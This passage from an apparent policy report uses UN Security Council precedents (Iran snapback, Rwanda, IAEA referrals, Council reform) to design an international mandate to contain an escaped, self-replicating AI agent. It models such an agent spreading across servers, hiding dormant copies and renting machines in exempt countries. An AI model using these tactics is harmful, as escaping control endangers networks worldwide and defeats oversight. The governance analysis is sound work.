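The two abstentions helped the side that wanted sanctions, because the relief needed nine votes to continue. On an ordinary draft imposing sanctions, the nine opponents of relief would have been just enough to pass it, but Russia or China could have vetoed it. Under snapback, the same split restored the sanctions. Snapback would also have restored them if France alone had voted against keeping the relief and the other fourteen members had voted for it.

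Russia and China made a last attempt on 26 September with a draft that would have moved the deal's end date to 18 April 2026. It failed by the same vote, four to nine with two abstentions. France said Iran had not met even minimal demands, such as explaining where 450 kilograms of enriched uranium were. The sanctions returned the following evening, New York time. They included an arms embargo, limits on ballistic missiles, asset freezes and travel bans (Massoud, 2025, *UN Security Council votes to reimpose 'snapback' sanctions on Iran*).

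Russia, China and Iran reject this result. Russia said that the three European governments had themselves persistently violated the deal and had no legal or procedural grounds to complain, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. China blamed the American withdrawal, which it said had deprived Iran of the deal's economic benefits and forced Iran to reduce its compliance. Iran called the procedure void and insisted that the restrictions would expire on 18 October. Britain replied that the resolution required only that a participant give notice of what it believed to be a serious breach.

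Britain's reading of the text is better, since the resolution sets no further test. The objection about fairness is harder to dismiss. The Europeans were using the deal's penalty clause after failing to deliver their own side of it, and in 2020 they had argued that the United States had lost the right to complain because of its conduct. However, the Europeans had stayed in the deal, which the Americans had left altogether.

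"There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," Russia's representative said on 26 September, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025). On 18 October the three governments wrote to the UN that resolution 2231 had expired. Governments have since disagreed about whether the sanctions bind them. In September 2026, according to The Times of Israel, Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to keep UN experts monitoring the sanctions, just as a veto had ended the North Korea panel.

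### Which default suits an AI defence

| | No end date | End date | Snapback |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the Council does nothing | The mandate continues | The mandate lapses | Suspended measures return after a complaint |
| What needs nine votes and no veto | Ending the mandate | Renewing the mandate | Keeping the measures suspended |
| Who gains | A permanent member that wants the mandate to continue | A permanent member that wants it to end | A state entitled to complain, if a permanent member backs it |
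| Example | Iraq, 1990–2003 | Syria and Mali, 2023; the North Korea panel, 2024 | Iran, 2025 |

An end date is riskier for a standing AI defence than for most sanctions. A month-long lapse in a travel ban lets a few people travel, while the same lapse in a defence can let an AI agent spread through servers that no outside party is allowed to protect. A hostile user can read the expiry date in the resolution and wait for it. Each renewal also gives every permanent member a chance to demand concessions.

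Each renewal gives the permanent members another chance to end the mandate with a veto. Suppose that each of the five has a 98% chance of not vetoing a given renewal, independently of the others, and that nine votes are always available. A single renewal then succeeds about 90% of the time, but the chance that ten annual renewals in a row all succeed is 36%. If the mandate is renewed every two years instead, its chance of lasting the decade is 60%.

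A mandate with no end date avoids a gap in defence but may entrench the operator. The operator would probably be a permanent member's government or a company under its control, and that government could veto the operator's removal. Other countries would also have less reason to maintain their own defences. After ten years they might not dare to end the mandate, even if the operator's government let them.

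Snapback could be used either to restart the defence or to end it. The Council could suspend the defence in quiet times and let a complaint about a dangerous agent reactivate it. Or it could leave the defence running and let a complaint about the operator end the mandate after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep it. The second version would protect countries from an abusive operator, but it would also let a permanent member shut down the defence for any reason.

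Different parts of the mandate should have different defaults. In North Korea's case, the Council made the sanctions permanent and the monitoring temporary, so Russia could end the monitoring, which reported on Russia's own conduct. For an AI defence, the inspectors who receive the operator's records should instead have no end date, while the power to enter servers and delete data should expire unless the Council renews it. The less intrusive power to suspend a machine could continue for a few months after a failed renewal, to give countries time to arrange their own protection.

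The operator's appointment should also end separately from the defence, and a reserve operator should be named in advance to take over. Otherwise members who distrust the operator can remove it only by giving up their protection. This would be hard to negotiate, because very few states or companies could run such a service and the reserve might be the operator's main rival. Permanent members might also reject inspectors they could never remove, but they would be more likely to agree before they knew whose conduct the inspectors would report on.

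### The mandate in the test case

Suppose the Council has authorized the defender to remove the agent from all three countries, and the permanent member has agreed to run the approved services on its own territory. The unprotected state has the most to fear from a mandate with no end date. Once the known copies are gone, its government will want the foreign operators to leave. If the defender's government is a permanent member, it can answer that a copy may still be hidden and veto any draft that ends the operation. Iraq struggled to prove that it had no banned weapons, and proving that no copy of a program exists would be harder.

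A six-month end date would give the unprotected state a way out, but the defence might stop too early. Either the permanent member or the ally's patron could veto a renewal. A copy that stayed inactive on a rented server for six months would outlast the mandate. If there were 256 copies and the defence had an independent 99% chance of finding each one, it would find them all only about 8% of the time.

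Snapback suits this stage best because a copy would probably survive. Once the defender had cleared the known copies, the Council could suspend its permission to enter servers. If two independent tests later confirmed a new copy, the permission would return after 24 hours unless the Council voted to keep it suspended. A single copy that doubled every six hours would become sixteen in that time, so the thirty days in Resolution 2231 would be far too long.

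The unprotected state could accept this more easily than a permanent foreign presence, though it could not stop the operators from coming back. A permanent member would probably insist that only its own operators return to its servers. If it then denied that the permission was back in force, as Russia denied that UN sanctions on Iran had returned, the defender would have to enter without its help and risk the confrontation between great powers that the veto was meant to prevent, or stay out.

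## Which cases the Council enforces and which it leaves alone

The Council treats similar cases differently for two separate reasons. First, a permanent member can veto any measure against itself or a country it protects, and the Council has never imposed sanctions on any of the five permanent members. Second, even where no permanent member objects, governments choose to take up some cases and ignore others, often because they don't think the matter is important enough to justify the burden of acting.

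Abolishing the veto would end the exemption, but it would not make governments send troops to countries they care little about. Even if governments were more willing to help, they could not get the Council to act for people whose rulers are protected by a veto.

### Whether states will act against any aggressor

Collective security began as an alternative to the balance of power, in which states arm themselves and form alliances against whoever looks most threatening. Ruggie's *Contingencies, Constraints, and Collective Security* (1974) traces collective security to the reaction against the power politics that led to the First World War.

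Inis Claude, an American political scientist, argued in the 1950s and 1960s that governments will not do what collective security requires, which is to treat aggression anywhere as their own concern and act against a friend as readily as against an enemy. Claude also thought collective security could work only if power was widely spread among states. If one state is nearly as strong as the rest together, they cannot overpower it even when they all keep their promise to act.

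John Mearsheimer made a harsher case against collective security in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994). He argued that governments often disagree about who the aggressor is, won't punish old friends or rescue old enemies, and would rather others bore the burden. He concluded that states cannot trust one another enough for collective security to work, and that a state which relied on it might be left without arms or allies when others failed to come to its defence.

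Charles and Clifford Kupchan replied in *The Promise of Collective Security* (1995) that the scheme need not be perfect to be worth having. If all members keep their promise, an aggressor faces a far larger coalition than ordinary alliances would produce. If only the states with something at stake join, the victim still has roughly the coalition it would have had without the scheme. Regular contact also makes governments less suspicious of one another.

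The Kupchans' argument works only if states keep their own defences and the institution does not obstruct those who want to help. In Bosnia the Council did obstruct them, and imperfect collective security was probably worse for the country than none. The Council had banned arms sales to all of Yugoslavia in September 1991. When war reached Bosnia the following year, the ban mostly hurt the Bosnian government, because the Bosnian Serbs had inherited weapons from the Yugoslav army. A draft resolution to exempt the government failed in June 1993, with six votes in favour and nine abstentions.

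Claude's point about the spread of power is the most worrying one for AI stabilization. If the offender is one of the few countries whose AI services can stop a capable agent, the others may be unable to compel that country under any voting rule.

### Need and interest in the record

Beardsley and Schmidt (2012), in *Following the Flag or Following the Charter?*, tested whether the Council responds mainly to need or to the interests of its permanent members. Across more than 270 international crises between 1945 and 2002, the severity of a crisis and its potential to escalate predicted the extent of UN involvement significantly better than the permanent members' private interests did. Beardsley and Schmidt concluded that the UN keeps closer to its Charter than its critics often suggest.

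However, UN involvement includes much that requires little from governments, such as mediation. Some conflicts don't even reach the Council's agenda. *Selective Attention* (Lundgren and Klamberg, 2022) found that of the 84 countries with internal armed conflicts between 1989 and 2019, only 43 came up in formal Council meetings. Sudan's conflicts were on the agenda 244 times, while the civil war in Sri Lanka, which was equally long and deadly, was never on it.

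In the same study, deadlier conflicts were more likely to reach the Council's agenda, but a thousandfold increase in deaths less than doubled the chance. A conflict with 25 battle deaths in a year had about a 35% chance, and an otherwise identical one with 25,000 had about a 60% chance.

Conflicts in countries that traded heavily with the United States were less likely to reach the Council's agenda, while those in countries politically close to Russia were more likely to. Lundgren and Klamberg suggest that the United States can deal with important matters elsewhere, for instance through NATO, and that Russia has fewer alternatives. They acknowledge that other members may have raised the conflicts in countries close to Russia to embarrass it.

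In *Civil Conflict and Agenda-Setting Speed in the United Nations Security Council*, Binder and Golub (2020) measured how long 276 episodes of civil conflict took to reach the Council's agenda. The Council met on Libya six days after the 2011 uprising became an armed conflict, but took more than ten years to consider the war in Uganda. Members' interests and disagreements appeared to matter more than the severity of a conflict. The elected members' interests count too, because no veto applies to the agenda.

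These findings contradict Beardsley and Schmidt less directly than they seem to, because the two pairs of researchers studied different kinds of conflict and measured different responses. Neither pair measured whether the Council will coerce a government that resists, which is the question that matters most for AI stabilization.

In *Paths to intervention* (2015), Martin Binder compared 31 major humanitarian crises from 1991 to 2004. He scored each between 0 and 1 on several conditions, such as the number of victims and the target state's power to resist, and looked for combinations of conditions that went with strong action. Strong action meant sanctions, peacekeepers with authority to fight, or military intervention, and the Council took it in 13 of the crises.

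Two combinations account for 11 of the 13. In both, many people were suffering and international institutions had already invested heavily in the crisis. In one, the crisis was also harming neighbouring countries, and in the other, the target had neither a strong army nor powerful allies. In every combination that led to weak action or none, the target had the power to resist through its army or its allies. Splitting Binder's scores at the midpoint shows the difference clearly.

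| Crises in which the Council took strong action | Target unable to resist | Target with a strong army or powerful allies |
|---|---|---|
| Large crisis | 11 of 13 | 1 of 10 |
| Smaller crisis | 0 of 2 | 1 of 6 |

Northern Iraq in 1991 was the only large crisis in which the Council coerced a target able to resist, and Iraq had just lost a war. Russia's two wars in Chechnya led only to humanitarian aid, and the conflicts in Kashmir and south-eastern Turkey led to no action.

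Thirty-one cases is a small sample, and a researcher must judge which allies count as powerful. But the gap between 11 of 13 and 1 of 10 is too wide for a few doubtful scores to explain. Need seems to determine which crises the Council considers for strong action, and the target's strength largely determines whether it acts. The permanent members' approval can't explain this by itself, because every Council action requires it. Binder cites other researchers who pointed out that explaining action by great-power interest is therefore nearly a tautology.

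New dangers lack the earlier investment that can encourage the UN to act. In *Why Does UN Humanitarian Intervention Remain Selective?* (Sustainable Security, 2017), a summary of his later book, Binder explains that governments want to protect the money and prestige they have already put into a crisis. When Bosnian Serbs took hundreds of UN peacekeepers hostage, for example, the UN escalated rather than withdraw. According to *Where, when, and how does the UN work to prevent civil war*, a study of self-determination disputes, UN decision-makers consider a dispute's history of conflict and the risk that it will spread through the region when deciding where to work on prevention. An escaped AI agent could spread faster than any war, but the UN would have no earlier operation to protect.

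### Rwanda in 1994

Rwanda shows that the Council's choice of cases can fail badly even when no member uses a veto. Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists killed about 800,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. The UN already had about 2,500 peacekeepers in the country. In January their commander, Roméo Dallaire, had told UN headquarters about secret weapons stores and an informant's warning of plans for mass killing, but headquarters refused him permission to seize the weapons.

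On 7 April, soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers, and Belgium withdrew its contingent. Two weeks later the Council voted unanimously to cut the force to about 270. American diplomats avoided calling the killings genocide, partly because the word might have obliged the United States to act. Eighteen American soldiers had died in a battle in Somalia the previous October, and the Clinton administration did not want to take part in another African mission.

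Rwanda's government, which was directing the killing, held one of the Council's elected seats. On 17 May it voted against an arms embargo on itself and lost by fourteen votes to one. The Council approved a new force of 5,500 that day, but by late July only about 550 soldiers were in the country. In June it authorized a French-led operation, which saved some people, though most of the victims were already dead.

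Binder scores each crisis by the strongest measure the Council took, so Rwanda gets the highest score for strong action. The score is correct by that standard, but it does not reflect the eleven weeks that passed before the French operation. His theory about earlier investment also fits Rwanda poorly, because the deaths of UN peacekeepers led to a withdrawal instead of an escalation.

A government might be more willing to lend AI services than soldiers, because none of its soldiers would die. But attackers could learn how the defence works each time it is used, and a mistake could damage another country's hospitals or banks. A government might well save its best services for its own networks and those of its friends. As in Rwanda, the Council could then pass a resolution that too few members were willing to carry out.

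### Referral by nuclear inspectors

Nuclear weapons provide the nearest precedent for enforcing limits on a dangerous technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert civilian material to make them. Its inspectors work under agreements those countries have signed.

If the inspectors find a violation, they report it to the IAEA's director general, who passes it to the agency's Board of Governors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the Board as having 35 members, with 13 seats for countries advanced in nuclear technology and 22 elected by the agency's members. The IAEA cannot punish violators itself, but the Board can find the country in non-compliance by a simple majority and report it to the Security Council.

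No member of the IAEA's Board has a veto, although the great powers had insisted on one over the Council's own investigations. The IAEA can investigate without their unanimous agreement because states commit to inspections under a separate treaty. A permanent member can still block enforcement by the Council, but it can't stop the Board from putting the evidence on record.

| Country | Board's report to the Council | What the Council did | What happened in the country |
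|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | July 1991 | Condemned the violations and demanded full access | Inspectors dismantled the weapons programme |
| North Korea | April 1993 and February 2003 | Urged it to stay in the non-proliferation treaty in 1993, but passed no resolution in response to the 2003 report | It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, and sanctions followed within days |
| Libya | March 2004, for information only | Welcomed Libya's decision to disarm | Libya had already agreed to give up its programme |
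| Iran | February 2006 | Imposed sanctions from December 2006 | Iran accepted limits in 2015, and later exceeded them |
| Syria | June 2011 | Nothing | Israel had already bombed the suspected reactor in 2007 |

Iraq was an easy case for enforcement because it had just lost a war and was under embargo. But the IAEA had inspected Iraq's declared sites for years without discovering the secret programme, and learned its full extent only after the war.

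China backed North Korea. When the Board reported the country again in 2003, after it had announced its withdrawal from the treaty, China opposed taking the matter further in the Council and preferred talks. The Council imposed nuclear sanctions more than three and a half years later, when North Korea already had the weapon they were supposed to prevent. Russia protected Syria, and the Board's report came too late to affect the Syrian reactor anyway.

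Iran is the best evidence that referral can work. An Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear sites in 2002, and Wasil and colleagues describe how IAEA inspections, a report to the Council, sanctions and negotiations led to the 2015 deal. Russia and China voted for the sanctions at that stage, after weakening them. The first sanctions came four years after the exposure, and the deal almost nine years after that. The deal later broke down, and governments still dispute the snapback of sanctions that followed. When the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance again on 12 June 2025, Israel attacked the next day without waiting for the Council.

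Across the five cases, the Council's response depended on who was protecting the country, even when the IAEA had reported on it. But the reports gave members better evidence than Powell's presentation on Iraq, and they came from a body that no single member controlled. An inspectorate for AI would be worth having for this alone. It might even help with the Council's choice of cases, because governments would want to protect the work it had already done in a country.

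### The exemption of the leading AI states

The nuclear system has its own exemption. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets only the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep such weapons. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) notes that these are the Security Council's five permanent members, and that the treaty gives them different duties from everyone else. They promise to work towards disarmament, but the treaty doesn't require them to accept inspections, and as permanent members they can veto enforcement.

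An AI regime that worked through the Council would have the same exemption in practice, even if its rules applied to everyone on paper. Most of the companies that build the most capable AI systems are based in the United States, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, or in China, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Two prominent exceptions, Google DeepMind in London and Mistral in Paris, are also in countries that hold a veto. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to an American company, so the United States could have vetoed any enforcement against their source.

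The problem is worse for AI than the comparison with nuclear weapons suggests. The five recognized nuclear powers already had their weapons when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, and its main purpose was to stop others from getting them. With AI, the danger may come from a leading developer's next system or from an accident in one of its tests. If the surveillance in Drexler's scheme left out American and Chinese developers, it would miss the places where a dangerous new capability is most likely to appear first.

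Other governments will notice which cases the Council enforces and which it leaves alone. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and warns that plans led by a club of technologically advanced states risk deepening global inequality. In 1946 the United States proposed putting the dangerous parts of nuclear technology under international control, and some historians of the plan think the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. One of the works in the review concludes that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and saw an advantage in keeping nuclear weapons from other states.

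Nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, even though its rules are unequal. Members give up nuclear weapons and in return get help with civilian nuclear power and some assurance that their neighbours are not building a bomb. Weaker states might likewise accept unequal AI rules in return for defensive services they could not build themselves. They would have less reason to accept if the main result was inspectors searching their servers while the leading developers carried on as before.

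### When partial enforcement reduces the risk

Defenders of selectivity say the alternative to enforcing some cases is enforcing none. In *Selective Security* (2008), Adam Roberts and Dominik Zaum argue that the Charter itself makes the Council selective, and that this has some virtues because it keeps the UN from taking on more than it can do and keeps the great powers working together. Enforcement in one place may also do some good elsewhere. In *Resolving Civil Wars Before they Start* (2017), Beardsley, Cunningham and White studied how Council resolutions make civil war less likely in self-determination disputes, by addressing the parties directly and by changing their incentives.

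This defence is convincing when preventing harm in one case does good whatever happens in the others. If the Council prevents one massacre and ignores another, it has still saved lives. The same is true of nuclear weapons up to a point, since fewer nuclear states probably means fewer chances of a nuclear war.

It also holds for AI if the risk is spread evenly. Suppose that ten countries each have an independent 2% chance of releasing a dangerous agent in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 18%. If perfect enforcement covers eight of the ten, the chance falls to about 4%.

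Now suppose that two exempt countries have most of the advanced developers. They each have an 8% chance, and the other eight have 0.5% each. The total is again nearly 19%, but perfect enforcement in the eight reduces it only to about 15%. Enforcement in four-fifths of the countries would therefore remove less than a fifth of the danger. These numbers are invented, and small countries may be more dangerous than this if a hostile user can run a copied model there. But the example shows why the number of countries under enforcement is a poor measure of how much safer the world is.

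Partial enforcement achieves less when a single source can undo the work done everywhere else. In 2003 several states in northern Nigeria suspended polio vaccination, and over the next few years the virus spread from there to about twenty countries that had been free of it. Most of them stopped their outbreaks by vaccinating again, so protecting themselves was worthwhile, but they could not eradicate the disease while one source remained.

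An AI agent can be harder to contain than a virus because it can choose where to go. If server companies in eight of ten countries check their customers, an agent can rent machines in the other two. Enforcement drives the remaining copies into the exempt countries. That could at least give those governments a stronger reason to act at home, and they have the police, technical experts and control over companies to do so. The government of an exempt country can still regulate its developers, but everyone else depends on its willingness to do so properly.

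### Enforcement in the test case

In the test case, only the unprotected state has neither a veto nor a powerful ally. In the crises Binder studied, the Council took most of its strong action against targets of that kind.

The Council might not act even in that case. The agent has not yet killed anyone, and both of Binder's combinations required great suffering and a large earlier UN effort. But an agent that might reach every member's networks would worry governments more than a distant civil war does. Less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council imposed duties on every state. It would probably move faster against the agent once its members had suffered damage.

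Suppose the copies are spread evenly across the three countries, double every six hours and can move freely between them. If the defender removes every copy in the unprotected state, the agent regains its earlier numbers in about three and a half hours. If the ally also lets the defender in, this takes about nine and a half hours. Until all three countries are clear, the defender could keep the unprotected state fairly safe by staying on its servers and removing new copies as they arrived. But that would be the permanent foreign presence that the state's government wants to avoid.

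If the permanent member had already agreed to inspections, an inspectorate like the IAEA could at least decide by majority vote to report the copies on that country's servers. The unprotected state could then ask that the resolution let foreign operators enter its servers only after inspectors confirm that the other two countries have started clearing theirs. This would be fairer, and it would give the Council a reason to press the permanent member. But if the permanent member refused, the unprotected state would have to either drop the condition or leave the agent on its servers.

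## Whose consent counts and who is left out

The unprotected state in the test case accepted the Council's authority when it joined the UN, so the Council can act without asking it again. The permanent member signed the same Charter but can veto each proposed action. For peacekeeping missions, the UN asks the host government before it sends peacekeepers. Diplomats call all of these arrangements "consent", although each protects different people.

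### Consent on joining, on arrival and at every vote

By joining the UN, a state gives general consent to the Security Council's decisions, because it accepts Articles 24 and 25 of the Charter before knowing what the Council will decide. Fifty-one states founded the UN, and the other 142 members joined later on terms they had no chance to negotiate. Leaving is hardly an option, since the Charter contains no procedure for it. Indonesia announced its withdrawal in January 1965 and was back within two years. Article 2(6) also requires the UN to ensure that non-members follow its principles as far as necessary to maintain peace, so a state outside the organization could not count on the Council not acting against it.

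The practice of seeking host consent came later. In November 1956, after Britain and France had vetoed action on Suez, the General Assembly created the UN's first armed peacekeeping force. *Preparing the UN Security Council for Today's Challenges* (Henry Huiyao Wang, 2025) describes it as a new model built on consent and neutrality. Egypt admitted the force, but Israel refused to have it on its side of the border. The force helped keep the two armies apart for more than ten years. In May 1967 Egypt told it to leave, the UN complied, and war broke out in June.

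Only the permanent members can individually refuse consent in each case, because any one of them can veto a substantive draft resolution. An elected member needs allies to block one. The Council's sanctions committees are an exception because they decide by consensus, which lets any of the fifteen members block a decision. India's ambassador has complained that governments use such rules as a "disguised de facto veto", according to News India Times' *India Demands Text-Based UNSC Reform at IGN Debates, Rejecting "Piecemeal" Veto Fixes*. If a committee of this kind had to approve each entry into a foreign server, any one of fifteen governments could block the defence, rather than any one of five.

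### When the host says no

Under Chapter VII the Council does not need the host state's consent, but it often asks for it. In August 2006 it approved a UN force of up to 17,300 troops for Darfur, in western Sudan, where government forces and allied militias had been killing civilians. Parts of the resolution invoked Chapter VII, but the Council still "invited" Sudan to consent. Sudan refused, and the force never deployed. Sudan later accepted a joint UN-African Union force, which took over only at the end of 2007.

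The Council asked for the host government's consent because soldiers need ports, fuel and visas, and a hostile government can withhold all of them. Even a weak state therefore has some practical protection that the Charter does not give it. AI services delivered over a network need no visas. The host state could disconnect its servers or cut its international cables, but it could not obstruct the defender for sixteen months as Sudan did. Host consent would count for less in AI stabilization than it ever has in peacekeeping, unless the Council required it.

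The kind of consent the services would need depends on what they do and when. Continuous monitoring of the sort Drexler wanted would start before any threat appeared, and so before a finding under Article 39. It would therefore need the host's agreement, which the host could withdraw at the worst moment, as Egypt did. A general rule modelled on resolution 1540 would avoid this problem, but foreign operators would see only what each government chose to report. Entering a server after a finding is legally simpler because the consent every state gave on joining the UN is enough, although a permanent member can always veto the decision.

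A government's agreement is also weak evidence of what its citizens want. Some rulers would welcome AI services searching their country's computers because the results could help them find opponents. Any limits on reading data would have to bind the host government as well as the operator.

### Who is missing from the table

None of the five permanent members named in Article 23 is in Africa or Latin America. Only four African states were among the UN's founders, since European powers still ruled most of the continent. President Roosevelt had wanted a permanent seat for Brazil, but Britain, the Soviet Union and some of his own advisers opposed it.

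| UN regional group | UN members | Permanent seats | Elected seats | Members per seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 0 | 3 | 18 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 1 | 2 | 18 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 0 | 2 | 16.5 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 1 | 11.5 |
| Western Europe and others, including the United States | 29 | 3 | 2 | 5.8 |

Africa has roughly a fifth of the Council's seats, about the same as its share of the world's population. Its complaint is mainly about power and continuity. If African states took strict turns, each would serve two years in every 36, and none would ever hold a veto. *A Permanent Seat at the Table of Power* (Magome, 2026) reports that Kenya's president, William Ruto, told the General Assembly in September 2026 that five nations have a permanent power "that the other 188 do not". Botswana's president made a similar demand about AI, saying that developing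 countries should help set its standards and safeguards and that they supply many of the minerals it depends on.

The Council has been enlarged only once, from eleven members to fifteen in 1965. It then had one seat for about every eight UN members, and now has one for about every thirteen. Governments have discussed further reform in a working group since 1993 and in formal intergovernmental negotiations since 2009, but their main positions are far apart and they still have no agreed draft to negotiate from.

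- Brazil, Germany, India and Japan want permanent seats. India also insists that every permanent member of a reformed Council have the veto for as long as anyone does.
- The African Union has asked since 2005 for at least two permanent seats with full rights, and five elected ones.
- A group led by Italy and Pakistan opposes any new permanent seats for individual countries. Pakistan would rather abolish the veto or restrict it and add elected members, according to Geo News' *'Institutional paralysis'* (2026).
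- China says that Africa should have priority, but it rejects deadlines, a step-by-step approach and any early move to negotiating a text, as Global Times' *UN Security Council reform should address over-representation of developed countries* (2026) reports. It speaks well of regional seats that would rotate.
- The United States said in 2024, under President Biden, that it would support two permanent African seats. It did not offer them a veto.

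According to Mail & Guardian's *The UN wants reform — but who will surrender power?* (2026), President Trump's speech in September 2026 contained no comparable plan for reform, and Britain's largely avoided the subject. IANS's *UNGA president 'intends to lead' UNSC reform process* (2026) reports that the General Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, intends to lead the Security Council reform process himself.

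The permanent members haven't needed to veto new permanent seats on the Security Council, because the candidates' regional rivals have done much of the blocking. Pakistan has opposed a seat for India, and Italy one for Germany. Trying to add permanent seats to an AI institution would probably start the same quarrels. It would be wiser not to name the members in the treaty. The IAEA's Board picks its technically advanced members every year, so a country that falls behind can lose its place without a treaty amendment.

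### A say for those who supply the force

The UN Charter lets some states outside the Security Council join its discussions, but not vote. Under Article 31, the Council may let any UN member join a discussion that specially affects its interests. Under Article 32, it must invite any state that is a party to the dispute under discussion.

Article 44 goes further. Once the Council has decided to use force, and before it calls on a state outside the Council for troops under Article 43, it must invite that state to "participate in the decisions" about how to use them, and the article does not add "without vote". Canada had pressed for the rule at San Francisco because it expected to supply soldiers and did not want the great powers alone to decide where to send them. The contributor has a say only in how its own contingent is used, not in whether to use force.

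No government has ever used Article 44, because none ever signed an Article 43 agreement. Troop contributors to peacekeeping missions have only a weaker substitute, the Council's 2001 promise to consult them in private meetings before it renews or changes a mandate. Nepal, Rwanda, Bangladesh and India have supplied the most peacekeepers in recent years, and they still complain that the Council consults them after it has decided.

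An AI version of Article 44 would give a state that lends defensive services a vote on how operators use them. That is worth copying, because it would make lending easier to justify at home. But the states that could lend such services already have plenty of influence, and several have a veto. A more useful rule would apply when the defender is about to enter a state's servers, and would let that state take part in deciding which machines the operators access, what they copy and when they leave. The state could not stop the operation, so the rule would not create another veto.

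### Why approval by fifteen states carries weight

Governments make some effort to win this narrow body's approval. *Cueing Foreign Elite Consensus or Divisions* (Mikulaschek 2017) cites a count in which international organizations authorized 8% of American uses of force abroad during the Cold War and 32% between 1989 and 1998. Nine votes are enough to pass a resolution, but sponsors usually want all fifteen, and 89% of the resolutions adopted from 1989 to 2014 were unanimous. Governments sometimes pay for this support. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a country rose by 59% while it held an elected seat.

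In 1966 Inis Claude, whose doubts about collective security came up earlier, explained this as collective legitimization. States want others to accept their actions as proper, and they treat the UN's verdict as the world's. Claude saw that verdict as more political than legal. He was writing about the whole UN, not only the Security Council, and in his day most such verdicts came from the General Assembly.

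*The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize* (Voeten 2005) argues that governments and citizens look to the Council for reassurance about the consequences of an intervention, not for an impartial judgement of right and wrong. If Russia, China and France go along with an American intervention, other states can infer that it stays within limits the great powers accept and probably won't start a wider conflict. If the Council refuses, they know that others may resist too. On this account, the Council's authority depends on a pact among the great powers to restrain the strongest of them, and it can work without representing the world fairly.

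*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), by Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, set three minimum standards for an international institution to deserve support. It must not persistently violate basic human rights, it must do better than any feasible alternative, and its conduct must roughly match its own rules and stated goals. It should also give outsiders enough information to challenge it. Buchanan and Keohane did not think the consent of states was sufficient, because many governments do not represent their people and weak states may have no real choice about joining. They did want the continuing consent of democratic states.

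The Council does reasonably well on the second standard, if only because nobody has a workable replacement. It does badly on the third because there is a visible gap between its goals and its conduct. It claims to act for all members but has never imposed sanctions on its five permanent members.

### The evidence from American opinion

Chapman and Reiter (2004), in *The United Nations Security Council and the Rally 'Round the Flag Effect*, measured how much US presidents' approval ratings rose during militarized disputes with other states from 1945 to 2001. After controlling for other influences, they found that the Council's support added up to 9 percentage points. This effect is large, but the evidence is historical rather than experimental. The Council backed American force only a few times in those years, notably over Korea and Kuwait, and voters might have liked the interventions it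 supported anyway.

Mikulaschek avoided this problem by inventing the cases. He gave a national sample of Americans two short scenarios, in random order. In one, a country had invaded its neighbour for power and resources. In the other, a genocide had killed more than 13,000 civilians. Respondents then said whether they favoured American military action. Support was six to ten points higher when the Council had approved the action unanimously than when it had approved it over some members' objections. After a unanimous vote, respondents were also less likely to blame their own government if the intervention ran into unexpected trouble. These effects appeared mainly among the large majority who trusted the Council at least a little.

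These results fit Claude and Voeten about equally well. People could take unanimity as the world's verdict, as Claude would expect, or as reassurance that no great power will interfere, as Voeten would. The history favours Voeten. Governments sought the Council's approval much more often once the Cold War had ended, although its membership was the same in 1990 as in 1980 and no fairer. The great powers had become more likely to agree. Neither study can test Buchanan and Keohane's argument, because public support for an institution doesn't show that the institution deserves it.

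Both studies also asked only what Americans thought of the American use of force. People in the target country might see a unanimous resolution as fifteen governments agreeing to ignore them. Their opinion matters more for AI stabilization, because the defender would need local technicians to cooperate and local customers to report problems.

If Voeten is right, a defence approved by both the United States and China would carry considerable weight, because each would have concluded that the other was not gaining an advantage. Other countries could find this less reassuring, because the pact he described restrains the strongest state, while an agreement between the two leading AI powers might restrain only the countries outside it.

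### Companies without a seat

States dominate nuclear technology, while private firms lead in AI. Ryan Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, concludes from this that an agency modelled on the IAEA would suit AI much less well. This goes too far, since the IAEA already inspects privately owned reactors in Japan, which it can do because the Japanese government agreed to the inspections and makes the utilities comply. The difficulty with AI is that the companies often know more than the governments supposed to supervise them.

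The Charter gives companies no rights or duties, so a Council order applies to a company only through some government's law. The Council's rules of procedure allow it to invite anyone competent to give it information, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face addressed it under these rules in September 2026. The Indian Express reported that Sam Altman told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". But if the Council authorizes a defence, the operator's engineers will still make many of the important decisions, such as how strong the evidence must be before a test flags a machine.

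The International Labour Organization, founded in 1919, is a precedent for giving private interests a vote. Each country sends two delegates from its government, one from its employers and one from its workers, and all four vote separately on treaties about working conditions. Governments still have to ratify the treaties. Employers know what a factory can do, and they find it harder to dismiss a rule they helped to write. The same could be true of AI companies and technical standards.

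Giving companies a vote is a much worse idea when the vote is on authorizing force. One company might own the escaped agent, the defensive services and the servers where the copies run. That company would be voting on its own liability, and its rivals would have reasons to vote for an operation that embarrassed it. The Security Council's sponsors argued that those who do the enforcing should be able to refuse. Applied here, that argument would give a veto to the firms whose mistakes made enforcement necessary.

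A company that runs the defence should therefore have no vote, but its government should write duties into its licence. The company could speak on technical questions but would have to stand aside when its own system was under suspicion.

### What more members would cost

About three-quarters of the world's people live in states without a veto. They would bear most of the harm if an AI agent escaped, and probably most of the harm if a defence misfired. This is a good reason to include their governments, but how they are included matters a great deal.

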